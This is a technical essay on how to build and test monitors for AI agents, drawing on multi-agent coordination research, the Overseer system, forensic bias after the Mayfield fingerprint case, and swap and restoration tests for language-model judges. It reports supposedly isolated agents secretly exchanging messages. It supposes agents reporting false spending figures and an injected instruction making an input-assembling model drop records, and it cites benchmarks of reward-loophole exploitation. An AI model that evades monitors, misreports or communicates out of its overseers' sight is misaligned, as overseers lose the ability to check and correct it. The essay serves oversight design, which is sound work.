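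Let H₁ be what has happened so far and H₂ any continuation of it. The task is monotonic if every acceptable outcome o of H₁ has an acceptable outcome o′ of H₂ with o ≤ o′, meaning that o′ keeps everything in o and may add to it. After two purchases of 40, an outcome that includes both is acceptable. Once the third agent has also spent 40, no acceptable outcome includes all three purchases.

According to a result called the CALM theorem, agents can be sure of completing a task correctly without coordination if and only if the task is monotonic. Coordination here means any mechanism that imposes an order or makes agents wait for each other, which is narrower than Malone and Crowston's definition. Ju turns the theorem into five questions about a proposed division of work:

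1. Do the parts draw on a shared, limited resource?
2. Does correctness require that something be absent?
3. Can one agent's output make another's acceptable output wrong?
4. Does correctness depend on the specific content of another agent's output?
5. Is every combination of the outputs valid?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is yes, the agents need coordination. If the first four answers are all no and the last is yes, they can work separately.

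Ju applied these questions to 65 common business workflows and judged that 48 (74%) could run without coordination, though 9 of those needed their steps in the right order. The other 17 all involved allocating a shared resource, such as money, staff or stock. In a set of 13,417 occupational tasks, which a language model classified, the share was 42%. These labels are judgements about one way of dividing each task, and three of ten workflows changed category when Ju divided them differently.

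One of the three was a product review in stages. If each stage only adds to the previous one, a monitor can check each stage once it has the previous stage's material. But if a later stage can reject an earlier one, a correct verdict can become wrong. Authorisation has the same weakness whenever someone can withdraw an approval, as Ruiz did in section 1.

The other two changed because Ju divided a shared resource in advance. An investment budget became a fixed allowance for each division, and a pool of technicians became regional teams. If the allowances b₁, b₂ and b₃ add up to at most 100 and each agent stays within its own, then

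x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ 100.

If each agent has its own allowance, a monitor can check each agent alone, but some of the budget may go unused. With allowances of 33, none of the three agents could make a purchase of 40, even if the other two spent nothing. If unused money moves between agents, the monitor can no longer check each one alone, because it has to confirm that one allowance fell when another rose.

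### Agents that worked separately

Ju also tested the distinction on ten tasks, each with three to five agents, using GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one condition, an orchestrator (a model that directs the others) assigned the work, passed on results and reconciled conflicts. In the other, each agent received only the description of its own part, and software joined the outputs without review.

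Four of the tasks had a shared limit:

- five divisions requested money from a budget of $50 million;
- four development teams proposed features for a work period with room for 200 story points, a measure of effort;
- four products needed time on two production lines, each available for 40 hours;
- five departments requested staff from a total of 25 positions.

Ju ran each of these tasks ten times with each model, and the separate agents broke the limit in all 120 runs. On the four tasks Ju classified as fully separable, separate agents produced valid results in at least 90% of runs with every model. The orchestrator largely solved the problem with shared limits, but used 2.9 to 4.4 times as many tokens on those tasks.

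The 120 failures count as closer to 12 distinct cases, because Ju set the models' temperature to 0, which makes their answers nearly repeatable. The result also depends on how much the agents asked for, since with smaller requests they would sometimes have stayed within the limit by luck. But a more capable model would still face the underlying difficulty, because an agent cannot adjust its request to others that it knows nothing about. At best, an agent that knew the limit and the number of agents could restrict itself to an equal share.

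### One figure from every agent

Ju checked the results with both a language model judge and a simple program. The program reads only dollar amounts, story points, production hours and headcounts. For agents that worked separately, it adds up their stated totals and compares the sum with the limit. The program agreed with the judge on all 120 failures.

The judge and the program agreed less often when an orchestrator had reconciled the requests. With Haiku 4.5, they gave the same verdict in only 22 of the 37 records that the program could read. Every disagreement arose because the judge, which had received the entire output, assessed the agents' initial requests instead of the final allocation. The program avoided this mistake because Ju had written it to look for the final table, but it failed to read three records.

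A monitor's input has breadth (how many parties it covers) and depth (how much it contains about each). The check on the trade fair budget needs full breadth but hardly any depth, because one figure per agent is enough as long as no agent is missing. If the monitor leaves out the third agent, it calculates a total of 80 and approves.

This suits input restriction well, because a bare number leaves an agent little room for framing. But an agent can still report a false number. If the third agent reports 0, the total again appears to be 80, and the error affects the verdict on all three agents. The company should therefore take the figures from its payment system and keep their provenance (section 7). The payment system also records every payment from the account, including those from an agent that nobody told the monitor about. If the limit is on promises, such as discounts that agents offer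 by email, there may be no such central record.

Simultaneous requests can also push spending over the limit. Suppose the first agent has spent 40, and the other two each ask for 40 at the same moment. If the monitor compares each request separately with the remaining 60, it approves both, and spending reaches 120. The monitor has to reserve 40 for one request before it considers the other. This is coordination in Ju's sense, since it imposes an order on the requests.

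### Monitoring a team by overhearing it

Sometimes a monitor can get no information from some agents and has to infer what they are doing. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes an early system of this kind, Overseer. Its published message logs date from 1999, long before today's language models. Overseer followed a team of 11 to 20 software agents, including helicopter pilots and a route planner, in a simulated evacuation.

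Overseer relied on overhearing the roughly 100 routine messages that the agents sent each other in a run. If 11 agents had instead reported every step they started or finished, they would have sent about 2,000 messages. Reports at regular intervals would have required about 50,000 messages in 15 minutes. The drawback was that an agent's activity usually changed without any message. On average, Overseer received one message for every 20 changes in activity.

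Overseer averaged less than 4% accuracy when it tracked each agent separately. When it also used knowledge of how the agents worked together, it averaged 84%, with a best result of 97%. Human novices averaged about 60% on the same task.

The knowledge came from the team's plan, which specified who carried out which steps with whom. If one transport helicopter announced that it had begun the transport step, Overseer inferred that the other transport helicopters had begun it too and that the escorts were escorting. It could also draw conclusions from silence. If some member of the team always announced the end of a flight, no announcement meant that the team was still flying.

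These inferences rule out most of the possibilities. If eleven agents can each be on any of ten steps, there are 10¹¹ possible combinations, but only ten if they always move from step to step together.

Overseer assumed that the agents' messages were truthful and that their coordination had succeeded. If one escort helicopter missed an announcement and stayed behind, Overseer would place it with the others. Its faster algorithm could not represent most disagreements between members of the same subteam. These assumptions may be acceptable for displaying the team's progress, but using them to check whether the agents coordinated is circular.

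Suppose the trade fair agents have a rule that the third may spend only what the others leave. From this rule and the first two purchases of 40 each, a monitor would infer that the third agent spent at most 20 and that the total is at most 100. If the third agent actually spent 40, the total is 120, and the monitor would miss the overspending it is meant to catch.

The monitor can more safely use knowledge of the agents' relationships to decide where to look. If the third agent is supposed to announce its purchase and does not, the monitor can query the payment system. It should not treat the silence as proof that nothing happened. In the evacuation, the route planner sent no answer because it had crashed, and the other agents waited a long time before concluding that it had failed.

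### Contact between supposedly isolated agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in the July incident mentioned in section 1. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, used an archive of those messages and about 1,300 transcripts of single agents' runs.

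A monitor that saw only one of those transcripts could have noticed its agent exchanging messages without permission, which would have been reason enough to raise an alarm. But it could not have established how many other agents were involved, whether any of them acted on what its agent wrote, or whether hundreds of other transcripts contained similar messages. Even a message giving the number of agents taking part would only be another agent's claim.

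In the experiments by Abrahamsson and colleagues, an agent's record showed even less. Agents running GPT-6 Astra saved an intermediate result in all 50 runs when other agents could read the store, and in all 50 when it was private. Their instructions were identical in both conditions, so the saving alone did not show whether another agent might use the result. An agent that read the result also could not see who had written it, because the store did not display authors.

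Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving agents separate stores unless sharing is intended, and logging which agent wrote each entry. A monitor can then flag any agent that reads another's entry. The monitor can check every agent with access to the store this way with almost no information about each one and without seeing the content of the entries.

The monitor does need to know slightly more than who wrote an entry and who read it. In one set of 50 runs with GPT-5 nano, agents read another agent's entry in 17. In 15 of those, the agents had only gone back to names they had saved something under themselves, and another agent had since overwritten the entry. A monitor that also checks whether the reader had used the name before would flag only the other 2 runs.

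### Handoffs between two agents

A handoff involves few parties, often only two, but the monitor may need a lot of information about both. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent writes a function that returns a list, while another writes code that expects a dictionary, a different data structure. The changes merge without conflict, but the resulting program doesn't work.

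The benchmark has 155 pairs of programming requests that seem to come from developers who don't know about each other. In complementary pairs, the two changes have to share an interface, as in this example. In contradictory pairs, both requests affect the same code and their separate solutions conflict, but a joint solution exists. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

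| Who did the work | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The single agent's failures show that some tasks were difficult even without a coordination problem. But the separate agents usually passed the tests for their own requests, so a monitor that ran only those tests would have approved many changes that failed when combined.

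Letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. They often discussed the right subject, but sometimes read a message too late or agreed on a design and then did not follow it. Agreement in the messages is therefore weak evidence that a handoff is correct, so the monitor has to compare what one agent delivered with what the other needs. Testing the combined program can replace much of that comparison, because the monitor then needs only the test result, but somebody has to write a test that covers the connection between the two parts.

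### Breadth and depth for each check

The conditions differ in how much breadth and depth they require.

| Check | Breadth: whom the monitor must cover | Depth: what it needs about each |
|---|---|---|
| Spending within a shared limit | Everyone who can draw on the resource | The amount spent or reserved |
| Spending within a fixed allowance | The agent that is spending | The amount and the allowance |
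| Ownership | The acting agent and whoever keeps the ownership record | The exact item, its current owner and any permission the owner gave |
| Nobody else is using an item | Everyone who might be using it | Whether they are using it |
| Handoff | The sender and the receiver | What one delivered, what the other needs and whether it arrived |
| Isolation | Everyone who can reach a shared store | Which entries each agent wrote and read |

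A single register entry can confirm that an agent owns a shared file it wants to delete, but a colleague's agent may still depend on the file. "Nobody else is using this file" is a claim about absence, the subject of Ju's second question, and no single agent's record can establish it. The company can narrow the check by requiring every user of a file to register. The monitor then needs to consult only one list, but users who don't register aren't protected.

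A designer can also overlook a shared condition. Ju considers this the most dangerous kind of misclassification, because treating a shared task as separable can produce wrong results, while the opposite mistake mainly adds overhead. In one borderline example, Ju classified writing marketing material for four channels as separable, although the criteria for a valid result required that the channels not contradict each other on the product's name. A monitor that reads only the press release cannot check this requirement.

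## Forensic examiners and the order in which they receive information

A designer can give a monitor a piece of information or withhold it. Forensic scientists have long debated the same choice for human checkers. They also use a third option, giving an examiner the information only after the examiner has recorded a first judgement. Much of their debate concerns fingerprints. An examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged mark a finger leaves at a crime scene, with a clear reference print from a known person.

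### The Mayfield error

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a latent fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. The FBI's computer searched millions of prints and listed 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, a second examiner confirmed this, and a unit chief agreed.

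According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI identified Mayfield as the source of the print on 19 March and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day, although a court-appointed expert had just agreed with the FBI's identification.

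The two men's prints were unusually similar. As many as 10 points (places where ridges end or split) were in matching positions in the latent print and Mayfield's print. The computer search made such a coincidence more likely because it looks for the most similar prints on file. Daoud's prints were not on file, so the best match it could return was a similar print from someone else.

The examiners then made the problem worse by reasoning backwards from Mayfield's print. Once they had found the matching points, they began to see others that were not there, because the clear details in his print influenced how they read the unclear ones in the latent print. They also explained away differences. The upper left part of the latent print did not fit Mayfield's finger at all, and they attributed it to a separate touch.

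The examiners did not know that Mayfield is a Muslim when they made the match. By 13 April, when the Spanish laboratory reported that its own comparison was negative, they knew this and also knew that he had represented a convicted terrorist. The Office of the Inspector General believed that this knowledge contributed to their failure to reconsider the match.

Mayfield's print was therefore the information that first misled the examiners. It could not be withheld, because they needed both prints to make a comparison.

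The second examiner knew the first one's conclusion. The Office found no compelling evidence that this contributed to the error, partly because the court's expert, who was under no pressure to agree with a colleague, made the same mistake. But the court had appointed that expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert presumably knew the FBI's answer too. In section 1's terms, the expert had more independence of incentive than the second examiner, but no more independence of information. We therefore can't infer from the expert's agreement what a reviewer who didn't know the first conclusion would have decided.

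### Five examiners and their own earlier matches

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used the Mayfield case to test five working examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year without being told when. For each one, the researchers found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real investigation in 2000. Two other experts, who received no context, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

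A colleague then handed each examiner the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One examiner again found a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

With five examiners, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The Wilson formula from section 2 gives a 95% interval of about 38% to 96% for the share who would change their verdict. Dror and colleagues reply that the result would still be serious even if they had tested another 45 examiners and none had changed. The share would then be 4 in 50, or 8%, which is a lot for evidence that can send people to prison.

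The experiment had no control group that saw the old prints again without the Madrid story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, cite a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10% of the time. If each of the five had changed with probability 0.1, independently, the chance of at least four changes would be

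5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,200. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless these pairs were much harder than average. If they were so hard that each examiner had an even chance of changing, the figure would be 19%.

All five pairs were true matches and the story suggested a non-match, so the experiment shows that context can make examiners miss a match. The FBI made the opposite error, a false match, and measuring that would have required pairs that did not match. The story was also extreme, because an examiner who believed it had excellent reason, unrelated to the ridges, to think that the prints came from different people.

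### Later evidence

Later research has covered many other kinds of evidence. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, published in 2025, cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. That count suggests the problem is widespread, but it does not show how large the effect typically is or how often it changes a real case.

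The effect of background information seems to depend on how clear the evidence is. Dror, Charlton and Péron describe an earlier experiment in which emotional background stories made students more likely to declare a match when the fingerprints were ambiguous, but had little effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly did not.

A score from a machine can act as context too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, also from 2025, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates that a search had supposedly returned. The researchers assigned similarity scores at random in one task and criminal histories at random in another. Participants thought candidates with higher scores, or with a history of similar crimes, looked more like the perpetrator. Every candidate was innocent, yet 74% of participants identified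 one as the perpetrator in the first task and 57% in the second. These totals include mistakes that people would have made without the false information, so they overstate its effect.

The result matters when a monitor passes suspicious cases to a human reviewer. If the reviewer sees the monitor's score before examining the case, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### Task-relevant information

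The US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015) recommends that examiners rely only on task-relevant information. Broadly, information is task-relevant if a competent examiner needs it to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence using an accepted method. "Task" here means the examiner's own analysis, whereas "task content" in section 1 means the work under review. For a monitor, the equivalent of task-relevant information is the information it needs for its check.

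A confession shows the difference. It is relevant to whether the suspect is guilty, but it is not relevant to a fingerprint comparison. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), a post on a blog about forensic science and law, connects the Commission's line with conditional independence. Let E be the features of the latent print, S the hypothesis that the suspect left it, and C the confession. The examiner's job is to say how strongly the features support S, which is the ratio

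P(E | S, C) / P(E | not S, C).

Whether the suspect confessed has no effect on which ridges a given finger leaves, so C drops out of both terms. If C is the fact that the print came from a curved bottle, it stays, and the examiner should know it, because a curved surface distorts prints and so changes how probable particular features are.

This also explains why a court should not want the examiner to use the confession, even though it is good evidence. Suppose that whoever left the print is the culprit, that the print's features are 5 times as probable if the suspect left it, and that the confession is 10 times as probable if he is guilty. The court should then multiply its odds of guilt by 50. If the examiner has already counted the confession and reports a strength of 50, the court will count it again and multiply its odds by 500. A company makes the same mistake if it treats two monitors'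 scores as separate evidence when one monitor has seen the other's score.

### Linear sequential unmasking

The Commission's line does not solve the problem in the Mayfield case, because the reference print is relevant and still biasing. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, with four further colleagues, proposed a procedure for such information, called linear sequential unmasking:

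1. The examiner studies the latent print alone and records its features.
2. The examiner records how confident each of those judgements is.
3. Only then does the examiner receive the reference print and compare the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first record, but only within limits.

An earlier version from 2008 allowed any revision as long as the examiner documented it. According to the 2015 letter, documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. However, a ban on all changes would preserve errors, because the reference print may alert the examiner to a real oversight.

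The letter suggests several compromises. A laboratory could cap the share of the analysis that an examiner may change, or allow additions but no deletions. It could also make the limit depend on the examiner's confidence. Examiners could revise features they had marked as doubtful fairly easily, but could change a confident judgement only after a blind review by a colleague, or not at all. If the first record contains many doubtful features, several examiners could study the latent print separately and agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference.

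In the Mayfield case, the FBI's examiners went wrong by adding features, so a rule that allows additions and forbids deletions would not have stopped them. A rule based on confidence might have, if the examiners had first marked the murky areas as unreadable. Even then, the 10 points of real similarity would have remained.

The Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI require examiners to document the latent print before the comparison. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI laboratory emphasized a linear approach more at least partly in response to the Office's findings on circular reasoning.

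### The expanded version

Many forensic judgements do not compare a trace with a reference. A pathologist determines a cause of death, for example, and an investigator decides what to collect at a crime scene. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the procedure to such work. They start from the finding that people can reach different decisions when they receive the same information in a different order. Examiners should begin with the evidence itself. After that, they should receive other relevant information in an order based on three criteria:

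- biasing power, or how strongly the information pushes towards one conclusion;
- objectivity, or how little room it leaves for interpretation;
- relevance, or how central it is to the analysis.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet. Someone rates each item from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and the examiner receives items with high ratings late or not at all. The table shows some of their suggested ratings, with the last two criteria reversed so that a high number is always bad.

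| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

These numbers are judgements informed by experiments. Quigley-McBride and colleagues expect them to vary from case to case and do not specify a cut-off for exclusion.

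One proposal for database rankings is to have one analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates, and another compare them in random order. The second analyst then sees the rankings and must document and justify any change of verdict. In a case like Mayfield's, this would have removed the ranking as a possible influence on the initial verdict, though the shuffled list would still have contained his print.

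### The case manager

Somebody has to know what is in the file to decide what the examiner may see. In many proposals this is a case manager, who reads everything, talks to the police, and passes on only what the examiner needs at each stage.

The case manager also handles information that should not affect the verdict but is a good reason to seek a new one. Two days after the Spanish laboratory reported a negative result, the FBI's examiners declared themselves "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The Office of the Inspector General thought that the FBI should have asked for the reasons and arranged a fresh examination by someone who had not yet taken a position. A case manager could have ordered that examination without telling the new examiner about either verdict. Similarly, if Marta Ruiz complains about a payment, the company can rerun the monitor without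 showing it her complaint, unless the complaint shows that she withdrew her approval.

But the case manager sees everything that is withheld from the examiner. A manager convinced of a suspect's guilt might send only that suspect's print for comparison, or classify an awkward fact as irrelevant. The examiner's verdict would still depend only on the supplied information, so it would satisfy the condition in section 1, even though the manager's bias had shaped that information.

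The worksheet is a partial check on the manager, who must record on it what was withheld and why, so that a supervisor or defence lawyer can challenge those choices later. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite experiments in which mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had followed such procedures, and less to experts whose judgement might have been biased. A laboratory can also reduce the manager's discretion by deciding in advance which kinds of information go to the examiner. Neither measure helps if the manager never records an item. To find such omissions, an auditor would have to compare a sample of complete files with what the examiners received.

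For an AI monitor, the equivalent of the case manager is whatever assembles its input. If that is ordinary code with fixed rules, an auditor can read the rules, and a persuasive email cannot change them. If it is a language model that reads the whole file, an injected instruction could lead it to leave out a crucial record, and the monitor could not detect the omission.

### Whether context makes examiners more accurate

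Critics of restriction can point out that context also helps examiners. One who doesn't know that a letter got wet may choose a chemical that cannot develop prints on it. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* raises a more general objection, which is that potentially biasing information might make conclusions more accurate overall. Statisticians often prefer a biased estimator for this reason. The average squared error of an estimate is

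error = bias² + variance.

An unbiased method with a variance of 9 has a mean squared error of 9. A method that is off by 1 on average but has a variance of 4 has a mean squared error of 5, so it is the better choice despite its bias.

Information that affects the choice of test usually meets the Commission's standard, since the examiner needs it to apply the method correctly, and the laboratory can supply it at the start. The laboratory can release other information in stages, after the examiner has recorded a first verdict. The examiner still eventually receives whatever could correct a mistake, so most of the benefit remains, and the first record shows what the verdict was without it. If an examiner moves from "inconclusive" to "match" after seeing a database ranking, a court can ask whether the ranking justified the change. If the examiner had seen the ranking from the start, nobody could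 have known that it made a difference.

This reply is less complete when the added information is irrelevant in the Commission's sense. A confession might well make the examiner right more often, because most people who confess are guilty. But the verdict would depend less on the print, and the court would still count the confession twice.

### Running a monitor twice

A human examiner cannot choose to forget a reference print. Dror, Charlton and Péron had to wait years and disguise the test so that examiners would not recognise their own past cases. A developer can restart a monitor from a blank state as often as necessary, with or without a given document. If the second run never receives the first verdict, it also avoids the bias towards earlier turns described in section 5.

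In the payment example from section 1, a monitor that saw only the approval record blocked the 60 payments with no approval on file, and one that saw the full file blocked 30 of the 40 whose approval Ruiz had withdrawn. If the company runs both, in that order, and holds any payment that either run blocks, it stops 90 of the 100 bad payments, however persuasive the agent's notes about telephone approvals are. If the second run clears a payment that the first one blocked, a person can check what in the full file changed the verdict.

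The drawback is more false alarms. If each of the two runs wrongly blocks 5% of good payments and the errors are independent, the company will hold 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, of them. It could reduce this by automatically lifting the first block when certain facts, such as a newly signed approval, have been verified.

Claude Code's classifier already works a little like this with subagents (section 2), because it reads a subagent's final report only after judging the subagent's actions.

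### Which item the monitor should read first

Forensic examiners start with the latent print because it is the ambiguous item, and the clear reference print can distort how they read it. In an authorisation check, the ambiguous item is often what the user said, while the command is usually exact. A monitor that reads "Clean up the PR" next to a force-push may interpret the sentence based on the command, just as the FBI's examiners interpreted smudges in the latent print based on the ridges in Mayfield's print.

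A monitor that followed the forensic order would first read only the user's messages and write down what they permit, with a confidence for each item. Given "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", it might record that the user authorised cancelling one stale job of their own. Software would then give the monitor the command and the facts about the named job. The monitor could reuse its first record until the user wrote again, so the extra step might add little computation. But neither people nor models can list everything that a request permits, so a developer would have to test whether the first step makes the monitor too strict.

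Some parts of the forensic procedure transfer less well to AI monitors. The procedure limits revisions according to stated confidence, which is useful only if a monitor's confident judgements are more often correct. Repeated runs of one model can also share a blind spot. In addition, an agent or an attacker may have written the text that a monitor receives at the second stage to persuade it, a risk that doesn't arise with a latent print. Delaying such text protects the first verdict but leaves the second as exposed as it would have been without the delay.

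## How to test whether a restricted monitor is independent and still informed

A developer who has restricted a monitor's input still needs to test separately whether irrelevant content affects its verdicts, whether the monitor lacks a fact it needs, and whether a second safeguard would catch what it misses. The payment figures in the examples below are invented.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the monitor judges the same action twice. The tester changes the surrounding task content between the two judgments, keeps everything the check requires fixed, and counts how often the verdict changes. If the monitor has independence of information, the verdict should change no more often than it would by chance.

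Chance can be considerable, because a language model may give different verdicts on identical input even at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, repeatedly ran four models that compare chatbot answers. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and the changes were concentrated in close calls. The tester therefore has to rerun the same cases without a swap and subtract:

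excess = share of verdicts changed by the swap − share changed by a plain rerun.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) used this measure to test whether rewording a safety policy, without changing its meaning, altered verdicts on agents' behaviour. GPT-5.4 mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts on a plain rerun, and rewording added only 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.7% on a rerun, but rewording added 3.6 points. Without subtracting the rerun changes, GPT-5.4 mini would have looked less stable than Claude Haiku 4.5.

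As an invented example, take 200 drafted payments, half of them properly approved. The agent writes a short reference on each, which the monitor receives. In one version the reference is "Invoice 2207", and in the other it is "Invoice 2207, routine, urgent". The verdict changes in 14 of the 200 pairs, and in 6 of 200 when the monitor simply judges the first version again. The excess is 7% − 3% = 4 points, with an approximate 95% interval of

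0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93/200 + 0.03 × 0.97/200) = 0.04 ± 0.043.

The interval includes zero, so these counts alone don't show that the reference has any effect. With 1,000 pairs and the same rates, the interval would run from about 2 to 6 points. (The formula treats the two counts as independent, which is only roughly true when the same payments produce both.)

The tester can learn more from the direction of the changes. If the wording has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way. Suppose 12 of the 14 go from "block" to "release" when the reference sounds urgent. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 1.3% of the time, so the reference probably sways the monitor. But counting directions misses influences that cancel out, so the tester needs the excess as well.

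### What to swap

Swapping only the withheld content reveals little about the monitor, because content it never receives cannot change its verdict. Verdicts should change about as often as they do when the monitor is rerun on the same input. The test is still worth running once to check the software, since a higher rate would suggest a leak, such as a cache that the agent can write to.

The more informative swaps are inside the supplied fields, such as file names, commit messages, payment references and approval comments, where the agent or an outsider may have chosen the wording. For code, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) lists changes such as random variable names, a comment attributing the code to an expert and a comment that misdescribes the task. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) leaves the code unchanged and attaches a note, for example that the code comes from a trusted source. Even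 routine additions can change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to a policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". Those figures don't subtract the changes that would occur when rerunning the monitor on the same input.

Someone also has to check that a swap adds no evidence. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare each reworded policy with the original on six points, including its scope and exceptions, and replaced any rewording the annotators did not all agree on. In the payment example, "urgent" is safe to add, but "Ruiz approved this by telephone" is a factual claim. A tester who wants to include it should attach it equally often to good and bad payments and tell the monitor so, as described in section 5.

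A monitor that releases everything would pass the swap test, so the tester also needs a second set of pairs in which the verdict should change, for example because the draft is for €81,400 and the approval for €18,400. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all in the expected direction. By contrast, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when the evidence was reversed in 493 pairs, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of them. A model like that might look stable in a swap test partly because the evidence has little effect on its verdicts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes testing software that generates both kinds of pair.

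### The restoration test

The restoration test checks whether a restricted monitor lacks information it needs. The tester takes cases with known answers, runs the monitor on its restricted input, then restores one withheld field and runs it again. This corrects some verdicts and makes others wrong. Han and colleagues did something similar when they replayed the results of earlier steps to a monitor (section 6).

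A test of a restricted monitor needs to compare its verdicts with the correct answers as well as count how many change. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), for example, measures how often explaining an unfamiliar term in a request changes a model's safety verdict, although the correct answer stays the same. That rate alone cannot show whether the model corrected a mistake or made a new one.

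In this invented example, the company tests three withheld fields on 200 bad and 200 good payments. With its restricted input, the monitor misses 40 of the bad payments and blocks 10 of the good ones.

| Field returned | Bad payments: corrected | Bad payments: spoiled | Good payments: corrected | Good payments: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of withdrawn approvals | 24 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Email thread with the supplier | 26 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
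| Agent's covering note | 3 | 21 | 7 | 1 |

The email thread corrects 30 verdicts and spoils 20, which seems to favour including it. But the test set is half bad payments, while in section 1 only 40 payments in 1,000 were bad. The costs differ too. There, a wrongly released payment cost 100 units and a wrongly blocked one cost 5. The expected gain per payment from adding a field is

G = π × L_miss × (c_b − s_b)/n_b + (1 − π) × L_block × (c_g − s_g)/n_g,

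where π is the share of real payments that are bad, L_miss and L_block are the two costs, c and s are the verdicts corrected and spoiled, and n is the number of test cases, with b for bad payments and g for good ones.

For the email thread, G = 0.04 × 100 × 18/200 − 0.96 × 5 × 8/200 = 0.36 − 0.19 = 0.17 units. G is 0.44 for the withdrawal record and −0.22 for the covering note. If wrongly blocking a payment meant a loss of 20 units instead of 5, G for the thread would be −0.41, so companies with the same counts could justifiably make different decisions.

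The withdrawal record clearly belongs in the input. The company should add it and then test the thread again, because the record alone may correct most of the mistakes that the thread corrected. It should also try returning some fields together, because one field may mislead the monitor without another, as "continué" could without the order to stand down (section 7).

Some corrections and some spoiled verdicts will come from random variation between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. Ayyagari recommends at least five. Fewer runs may be enough to estimate an average rate over many cases, as in the swap test. Weng and colleagues used three reruns per case, and doubling that number changed their estimated rerun rates by at most 0.4 points.

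A field can also improve a monitor's verdicts by giving away the answer. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) had a DeepSeek model judge proposed agent actions with and without a short description that a person had written for each test case. On one set of 189 actions, the descriptions eliminated all 5 misses and 8 of the 13 false alarms and introduced no new errors, but they often named the threat. On another set of 630 actions, the descriptions made almost no difference. Before trusting a restoration test, the developer should check that the field will exist when the monitor is in use and that nobody wrote it knowing the correct verdict.

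### Misses and false alarms in AutoMonitor-Bench

Returning a field to the monitor usually means adding an instruction about how to use it, and instructions alone can make a monitor stricter or more lenient. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) gives a sense of how much. It has 1,505 pairs of responses, one with misconduct and one without, from question answering, programming and reasoning tasks. The misconduct includes insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, and exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored.

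Across 22 models, those that missed less misconduct tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The tradeoff also appeared when the same model received a different prompt. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, while the other also asked the monitor to categorise any misconduct, rate its severity and quote evidence. The last two columns of the table show informedness, calculated from the published rates.

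| Monitor | Missed, yes/no | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, yes/no | False alarms, with evidence | Informedness, yes/no | Informedness, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% | 0.31 | 0.44 |

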